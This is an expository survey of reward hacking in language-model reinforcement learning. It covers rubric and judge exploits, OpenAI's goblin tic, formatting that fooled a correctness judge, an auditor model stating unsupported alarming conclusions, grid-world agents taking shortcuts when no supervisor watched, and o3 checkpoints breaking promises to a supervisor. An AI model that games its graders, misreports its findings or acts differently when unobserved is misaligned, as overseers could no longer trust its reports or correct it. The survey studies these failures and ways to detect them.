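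Training a model to imitate examples of tool use does not guarantee that it will keep calling tools during reinforcement learning. Mini-o3 had already learned to zoom but almost stopped under outcome reward, and S1-VL had seen 72,000 examples of image operations but stopped using them because of a flawed penalty. Mini-o3's accuracy rose as its calls declined, so it may have stopped making calls it no longer needed. S1-VL's reward, however, favored direct answers whether or not a crop would have helped.

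Outcome reward alone therefore looks like the better default once a model can make working calls, and a bonus is easiest to justify before then. None of these experiments switched off a tool bonus partway through training. In the closest test, Kim and colleagues removed their entropy term after 60 steps in one run, and accuracy reached 62.5%, compared with 62.9% when the term stayed on. A temporary tool bonus might also work, but this result may not carry over, because the entropy term encouraged varied exploration while the tool bonus mostly taught the policy to repeat the same crops.

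## Rewards for style, scored by another model

A program can count tool calls, but it cannot measure how playful, kind or well argued an answer is, so developers often use a second language model as a judge of such qualities. The judge receives the prompt and the answer, and scores the answer using written instructions about what to look for. The score can be a shaping term or the whole reward.

### From an answer to a score

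Some judges give one overall mark. Others work through a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and decide whether the answer meets each one:

reward = (weight of the criteria met) / (weight of all criteria).

Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to telling the patient to go to hospital and a weight of 1 to each of five easier points, such as mentioning a follow-up appointment. An answer that makes only the five easier points earns 5/10, the same as one that only tells the patient to go to hospital. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a route to reward hacking.

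Rubrics also tend to reward what an answer includes more than what it leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they examined was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

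A weaker judge adds errors of its own. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and looked at the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. All three frontier models rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end.

### How a superficial feature earns points

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Even a small bias can matter. Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt varies by about one point, and the judge adds 0.1 to answers with a certain turn of phrase. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the phrase adds only about 0.1 to an answer's advantage. But it does so on every prompt where it appears, whereas what makes an answer good differs from prompt to prompt.

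To study this under controlled conditions, Wang and colleagues deliberately added biases to the reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on medical questions. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the normal judge's score levelled off or fell while the total reward rose.

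The timing depended on how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. The odds ratio below is the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
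| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the features more closely associated with success came first, probably because training reinforces them along with the good answers that contain them. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and a bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most real biases. The damage also varied. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, 44.4 with the bonus for specific words, and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

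### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a superficial feature that reached a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked that the check include those words. It showed that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

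The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that "goblin" mentions were concentrated in one personality setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality at the time, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. The request for playful language could explain some of that difference by itself, so the concentration did not yet show that training was responsible.

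OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not say how it computed this reward, though a model judge would be the obvious way to score a personality.

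Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that goblins simply appeared in tasks with higher scores. But an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plainer word and score the answer again. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, and it doesn't measure how large the difference was.

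OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality prompt was present, but mentions of goblins without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 10% to 30%, a rate of 0.1% without it would have risen to about 0.3%. Most mentions would still appear with the prompt, even though the rate had also tripled without it.

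Later training probably reinforced the tic. Developers often reuse a model's outputs in the next round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as tics, whereas most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the text needs to communicate, so word counts can't identify tics without context.

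OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 without retraining. For future training, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

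### Why the habit spread

Experiments on smaller models suggest that habits of style spread especially easily. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using various judges and other graders. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly learned that answer for that one question. In all eight runs where a grader rewarded longer answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions, since a style, unlike a fact, can apply to any question.

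A judge's verdicts on some questions can also affect the model's answers to similar ones. In one set of runs, a strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that were not in its training, Llama-3.1-8B then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked that phrase, it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had learned to withhold answers it still knew.

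How far a habit spreads also depends on the prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under the others. They used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so this only partly recreates OpenAI's case. The habit spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant" but little after training under some of the more distinctive prompts. Across this and three other behaviours, habits spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

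Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread to other prompts. In models that learned to mention goblins under a particular prompt, the mention rate was on average 63.5 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. The gap was only 4.8 points in models that had first learned the habit with no system prompt. Part of that result is expected, since the first stage had already taught them to mention goblins everywhere. But the first stage also increased the spread to other prompts when the two stages taught different behaviours. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that reusing outputs in general training data helped the goblin habit spread.

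Zhao and colleagues also tested a fix that penalizes the model for changing how it responds under a reference prompt. In a reinforcement learning experiment, it cut the rate of reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept the gains in accuracy. They did not test it on a style reward in reinforcement learning.

A reward for one trait can also change others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured 24 traits while raising one at a time. In some runs, they did this by using a judge's score as the GRPO reward. Across all their methods, the average change in the other traits was about a quarter as large as the change in the target. That figure ignores the direction of each change, so it includes some noise and general drift from training.

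### Gaming or by-product

The goblins may not count as gaming. The Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playful language, and a goblin metaphor is arguably playful at first, though probably not by the twentieth use. Identifying when the metaphor stopped being playful would require a separate measure of playfulness. Goblin mentions made without the Nerdy prompt did not increase that reward, so they are better described as a by-product.

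Under either description, the model produced some creature metaphors by chance, the reward scored them slightly higher, and the update made them more likely. The model did not need to know that goblins scored well. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies this kind of selection in a small model trained on mathematics with a judge that sometimes accepted empty tricks, such as a lone bracket, as correct answers. For each trick, the researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the trick the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. The researchers had planted the tricks in earlier training to make them common enough to study, so the result may not hold for exploits that a larger model finds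 by reasoning about its judge.

### When the judged score is the main reward

A style bias can do more harm when the judge's score is the main reward, because no other term measures success. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an accidental example. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, with GPT-4o comparing each response with the known answer. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

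The model had not learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the trained model's responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The original model's responses contained it 8.0% of the time. (Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but the results show that it is a share of all responses.) Of the responses marked correct, 85% lacked the reference answer. Word matching can miss a correct paraphrase, but not often enough to explain that gap.

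The model had learned to use headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections labelled "Key context". The earlier format bonuses rewarded layout through an explicit rule, but here layout raised a score that was supposed to measure correctness. Five repeat gradings gave scores between 32.0% and 34.0%, so random variation in the judge did not cause the increase.

Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to existing responses without changing their answers. The original model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, it rose to 20.0%, while the exploiting model's score fell from 31.3% to 30.0%, presumably because its layout already suited the judge. This is good evidence of a formatting bias but not quite proof, because the reformatting models might have added correct answers, and Su does not report checking the reformatted responses against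 the reference answers.

Su replaced the judge's long, example-filled instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. The shorter prompt may well be harder to exploit, but the original was exploited in only one of 16 runs. The new judge also scores the evaluations, so a bias in it could go unnoticed.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question a target model and uncover hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation individually, in two ways. One reward measured how concerning the target's behaviour appeared, and the other gave a pass or fail on targets with a behaviour planted in their system prompt. The trained model exploited both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings, sometimes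 by pressing targets to confess, or by stating conclusions that its investigation had not established.

Comparing investigations worked better than scoring them individually. A judge saw two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and chose the better one. Dramatic claims earned less reward this way, perhaps because the judge could see what the other investigation found instead of having to decide from one report alone how alarming a finding ought to look. A judge could still prefer the more polished of two weak reports.

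Comparison alone did not stop the auditor from raising too many false alarms, so Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find. When these made up half of each batch, Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku increasingly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses, instead of pushing for a confession. It also performed well on targets whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning, which it had not seen in training.

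## What the cases share and where they differ

All seven kinds of reward failed where the scorer measured something other than what the developer wanted. The table lists the main failures of each kind and the repair best supported by evidence.

| Reward | What the developer wanted | What the scorer measured | What the policy did | Effect on the target | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Answers a program can find and check | Tags and layout | Put guesses or filler in the right tags | Layout improved; accuracy collapsed in a very small model but rose in larger ones | Stricter rules; a bonus only for correct answers |
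| Stated confidence | Honest estimates | Fit between confidence and result | Gave worthless answers with zero confidence | Calibration looked perfect; accuracy fell to zero | A correctness reward at least as large as the Brier penalty |
| Certainty or agreement | Correct answers without labels | Token probabilities or majority votes | Repeated itself or gave one stock answer | Accuracy rose, then collapsed | Small problem sets; labels fixed in advance |
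| Length | Thorough or concise reasoning | Number of tokens | Padded its reasoning or guessed at once | Accuracy usually fell | Rewarding brevity only in correct answers, and less on hard problems |
| Reasoning steps | Sound reasoning | Sum of step scores | Added trivial steps or skipped the calculations | Accuracy fell sharply | Limits on the step total, plus a correctness reward |
| Tool use | Useful calls | Presence or number of calls | Ran empty code or zoomed in needlessly | Accuracy changed little | Worked examples, then outcome reward alone |
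| Style | A pleasant or convincing answer | Another model's score | Repeated a verbal tic or decorated wrong answers | Ranged from odd metaphors to false credit for accuracy | Removing the reward; comparing answers in pairs |

The table overstates how often added rewards fail, because researchers are more likely to write up a striking exploit than an uneventful run. The language term in *DeepSeek-R1* worked, as did the Brier penalty when combined with a correctness reward. Added rewards also worked in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Rewarding Qwen2.5 models only for correct answers did not reliably produce reasoning that affected the answer, or reasoning that was enough for a reader to reach the same answer. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both without lowering accuracy. The preserved accuracy is stronger evidence than the improved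 scores, because the models were trained directly on those scores.

### Four proposed patterns

A policy often learns first whatever is rewarded most often in its current rollouts, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. The half-billion-parameter model trained on format alone had nearly perfect layout within 20 steps. Hong and colleagues' policy wrote working programs before it wrote empty comments, although comments take less effort. Gemma's behavior is harder to explain. It learned to decline hard questions under the doubled Brier penalty but rarely did so under the log penalty, even though the log penalty made declining more attractive.

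Gaming also tends to concentrate on hard problems, but several cases go the other way. Unsafe confidence rewards did the most damage on hard questions, and the cosine length reward led to repetition there. Bonuses for tool calls, however, have the most influence on easy questions, and one length penalty cost far more accuracy on grade-school problems than on competition problems. An added term decides the ranking whenever the main reward is equal across a group. If each of eight rollouts succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability

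p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

That is 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and less than 1% when p is 0.5. An ungated bonus therefore dominates on very hard and very easy problems, while a bonus given only for correct answers dominates only on very easy ones.

Exploits of the main reward seem to follow the simpler pattern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step tasks with tools and opportunities to cheat. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution.

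The best-supported pattern is that models exploit whatever the reward formula leaves unchecked. When step scores were summed, models added extra steps, and when responses were divided at blank lines, models wrote responses without blank lines. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports the same pattern for a main reward. The models had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the checker tested only whether the output labelled each example correctly. The trained models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one.

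Yet some odd behaviour did not raise the reward. One model trained with a safe confidence reward put random numbers in its answer tags, and mentions of goblins spread to prompts where OpenAI had not applied the playful-personality reward. Some exploits that would have raised the reward also never appeared, such as giving up on BigMath problems under the doubled Brier penalty. Reading the formula can therefore show which exploits would raise the reward, but not which ones a policy will learn or what other behaviour it will develop.

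Early gains were often followed by a decline. In one experiment, accuracy under majority voting peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training on summed step scores collapsed much earlier, at step 25, and the small format-only model got worse almost from the start. Majority voting on 32 problems, however, stayed stable for all 600 steps.

### Differences that change the outcome

Including a main reward made a large difference where researchers tested it directly. Training on the Brier score alone drove accuracy to zero, but adding a correctness reward preserved it. Correct answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to stabilise training on step scores, but not when researchers doubled the weight on those scores. A main reward does not protect accuracy if another term outweighs it, or if GRPO enlarges that term in groups with no correct answer, as with the 200-token brevity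 bonus.

Rules and learned scorers differ mainly in how easy they are to repair. A developer can read a rule and list what it ignores, as Xie and colleagues did when they tightened their tag checks. A learned scorer's mistakes are harder to list, and the policy can keep finding more of them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, stronger judges rejected a growing share of the newly gained credits as training went on. But rules are not necessarily less harmful. The brevity bonus, a simple length check, cut the share of problems solved by about two thirds.

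A bounded reward term has a fixed maximum, while an accumulating one adds more reward for every step or target. Accumulation explains the boat race and the padded solutions. A bounded term can still be harmful on problems where the policy is unlikely to earn the main reward.

Some gaming, such as needless zooms and finely divided steps, lowered test accuracy little or not at all, so a developer who tracked only correct answers would have missed it. Such habits may still waste computation or carry over to other tasks. The model trained for brevity, for example, may have carried over its habit when it skimmed a text for spelling mistakes.

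### What each repair guarantees

Gating, bounding, potential-based shaping and proper scoring offer different guarantees. For gating and bounding, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and the developer adds a term worth between 0 and w. Let p\* be the best success rate any policy can reach on a problem, and let p be the success rate of the policy with the highest total reward.

Here, p is the accuracy of the policy that maximises total reward, and p\* is the highest accuracy any policy can reach. A correct answer earns 1, and the added term ranges from 0 to w. If incorrect answers can also earn the term, the reward-maximising policy's average reward is at most p + w. It is also at least p\*, because the most accurate policy would earn at least that much. Therefore p ≥ p\* − w. If only correct answers can earn the term, the average reward is at most p × (1 + w), so p ≥ p\* / (1 + w).

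The two guarantees differ most on hard problems. If p\* is 0.05 and w is 0.1, the ungated guarantee allows the success rate to fall to zero, while the gated one keeps it at 0.045 or higher. If p\* is 0.95, the lower limit is 0.85 without the gate and 0.86 with it.

| Repair | Guarantee for the highest-reward policy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding | Success rate falls by at most w | Giving up on problems with a success rate below w |
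| Gating | Success rate falls by at most a factor of 1 + w | Empty calls or other extras in correct answers |
| Potential-based shaping | The same policies are best as without the term | Slow or misdirected learning; no effect in basic GRPO |
| Proper scoring | Stated confidence equals the chance of being right | Worthless answers, unless a right answer always earns more than a wrong one |

These guarantees apply to average rewards before normalisation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can remove the protection of a small weight and make "Unknown" more attractive than an honest attempt, even under a safe confidence reward. When Li and colleagues gave brevity a weight of 0.1 and correctness 0.9, the bound would have limited the drop in single-attempt success to about 11 percentage points. The share of problems solved within four attempts fell by 42 points. The two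 measures aren't directly comparable, but a drop that large suggests that the bound did not hold in training.

Of the methods covered here, potential-based shaping has the strongest guarantee but the least experimental support. Gating has better experimental support, at least for length terms, but it needs a reliable test of correctness and discards what the agent could learn from failed attempts.

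### When one reward can be hacked relative to another

The boat race, the padded solutions and the nine-token guesses all involve two rewards that rank policies differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies A and B such that

proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B, but true reward of A < true reward of B.

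If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

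Randomness makes even the better proxy hackable. Suppose policy A cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, while policy B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. A has the higher proxy reward, 0.6 against 0.5, but B has the higher true reward, 1.5 against 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not help.

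Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the ranking of policies, but most other shaping terms fail it. Hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats two rewards as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, whether or not training would ever move from one policy to the other.

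The theorem also does not transfer directly to language models. It requires a set of policies in which every action probability can vary a little independently of the others. A language model's probabilities cannot all vary independently, because there are vastly more possible texts than parameters. For infinite sets without that freedom, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a useful unhackable pair and another that does not.

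Finite sets always allow such pairs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a trained one and a reference. A developer who has an independent measure of the true reward can then test whether a gain in the proxy came with a loss in the true reward.

### Proxies whose correlation breaks

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on a similar comparison. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

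In a traffic simulator, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys under ordinary driving. After training on speed, the automated cars blocked the ramps onto the highway. Traffic already on the highway moved faster, but cars stuck behind the automated ones waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps this way, so the ordinary driving data contained few cases where high average speed came with long journeys.

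Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The σs are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It equals the new policy's probability of each situation and action divided by the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

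Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the policy moved further for the same gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The result supports penalising χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. If the base policy writes a response once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy always writes it, the KL divergence is only 6.9, but χ² is 999. In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty 16.94, but the difference between the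 two penalties is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

For a model that writes a single response, penalising changes in its choices is equivalent to penalising changes in the situations it reaches. For an agent that uses tools over many turns, the two penalties can differ greatly. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes in each dose led to very different blood sugar levels. Penalising changes in the doses did not improve on the base policy, but penalising changes in the situations did. The penalty on situations requires training another network to estimate how unusual each situation is.

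Three assumptions limit what the bound can do for shaping terms:

- **A positive correlation.** Brevity may correlate negatively with correctness on problems that need long solutions, and the bound then does not apply.
- **A known correlation.** Estimating r requires some measure of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also criticises the method for optimising against one fixed proxy, without strong guarantees for the wider class of proxies with a similar correlation.
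- **A base policy worth staying near.** DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to do far better than its starting model, and a penalty strong enough to rule out exploits could also have prevented much of that improvement.

The base policy is also a low threshold. A shaping term that cancels half the benefit of training still leaves the model better than the base policy, so by this definition no reward hacking has occurred.

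### Language agents in grid worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. In the puzzles that test for gaming, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao could see both. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward.

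In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts it as unsafe either way. The 14-billion-parameter model got an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25. In Boat Race, a simplified version of the game with the circling boat, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth over one arrow tile, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score of about 0.

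Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to poor exploration: the models found a rewarding strategy at once and never tried the safe one. Of the remedies they tested, crediting individual steps and showing the model more of its past moves made no difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. A small reward for unpredictability had no effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

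Insufficient exploration is probably only part of the explanation. A larger Qwen model that completed laps without this training had a hidden score of 48, but its observed reward was 24, barely more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. GRPO would therefore have favored laps only weakly, even if the policy had tried them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward whenever the supervisor is absent, so further exploration could have reinforced it.

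A puzzle without a hidden score produced a failure like those caused by length penalties. The agent had to cross an island to reach a goal and lost one point per step. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it, which ended the attempt. They kept doing so because failing quickly lost fewer points than searching for a long time without success. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal, but other runs did not. All the models learned well in Distributional Shift, where the reward matched the aim and the test layout differed from the training layout.

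The untrained Qwen2.5 models scored near the minimum on both the observed and hidden rewards, so training appears to have raised the hidden scores in many runs, though by less than the observed scores. That would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the boat never completed a lap.

### Whether training makes a model pursue reward in general

None of the exploits described so far requires a model to know that a grader exists. A model that did know about its grader could look for whatever it expected the grader to reward, including in new tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI.

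Good behaviour alone cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants to do what its developer intended, because both behave well when the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies on invented articles and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

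grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy).

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing two copies keeps a general increase in list comprehensions from being mistaken for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs in training documents instead of the prompt because models often recognise a stated grader preference as a test.

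They applied this method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader gap grew just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents.

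Another test asked the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task that required the tool. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that graders reward task completion and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An earlier checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint had already broken promises at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of its gap came from the lower rate in the copy that learned that graders reward honesty.

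To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training changed another model, Kimi K2.5, much less. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

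*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This was one person's course project, but the code and outputs are public. The result suggests that such training does not always cause the increase seen in o3. It does not refute the original finding, because the models and their training differ in many ways.

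Olmo does seem to have become more aware of being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, by researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, compared two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned being evaluated roughly twice as often. This finding is compatible with the failed replication, because a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever grades it.

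The o3 and Olmo comparisons do not separate the effects of shaping terms from those of the main reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate these effects.

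## Detecting gaming from the measurements of a training run

Average total reward can rise while the agent gets worse at the main task, because the total adds the main reward to the shaping terms, and a gain in one can outweigh a loss in another. In this invented log, the reward is accuracy plus half the format score.

| Step | Accuracy | Format | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
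| 100 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Better formatting adds 0.25 to the total reward and lower accuracy subtracts 0.10, so the total rises by 0.15 even though the policy solves a quarter fewer problems. Because accuracy has twice the weight of format, the total rises whenever the increase in the format score is more than twice the drop in accuracy.

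The separate columns reveal the loss but not its cause. The policy may have dropped its working and kept the tags, or accuracy may have fallen because the updates were too large. To tell such causes apart, a developer needs more measurements:

1. Before training, score some hand-made exploits and run the starting model through every test.
2. At each step, log every reward term separately, along with the share of groups in which the main reward differs between rollouts.
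3. At regular checkpoints, run an independent measure and split the results by difficulty.
4. Track response length, entropy, abstention, tool calls and distance from the starting model.
5. When something looks wrong, read the rollouts and compare the run with a control.

### Logging each term

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run in which two reward terms moved in opposite directions. The policy was learning to judge answers by writing critiques of them. One reward depended on how closely its critiques matched human-written ones, as scored by a comparison model, and the other depended on the outcome. Late in training, the critique reward rose implausibly, the outcome reward fell and responses became very long, because the policy was repeating identical critiques. The developers then instructed the comparison model to check for repetition first.

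Logging each reward term separately can also show that a term has stopped contributing. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. About 90% of responses were cut off at the 1,024-token limit, and unfinished responses earned no reward for correctness. The run therefore improved only format and finishing within the limit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos raised the limit to 1,536 tokens.

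A rise in one reward term while another falls doesn't always indicate gaming. A developer may accept a small loss on one term for a gain on another, as DeepSeek did with its language reward. Gaming can also occur while the terms rise together, if the policy has found outputs that the main scorer wrongly rates highly.

### An independent measure

An earlier version of the critique experiment rewarded recall, the share of the human critics' points that the policy's critiques covered. The policy learned to write far too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell, so only the benchmarks revealed the problem. The misled SimpleQA judge is a more dangerous case because the evaluation's scorer had the same weakness as the training reward.

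An independent measure can also help show that an improvement is real. When Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models, they tracked how realistic its investigations were without rewarding realism separately. The realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The judge that compared investigations may have favored realistic ones, so the measure was only partly independent. Still, an auditor that had only learned to sound alarming would probably not have improved this much.

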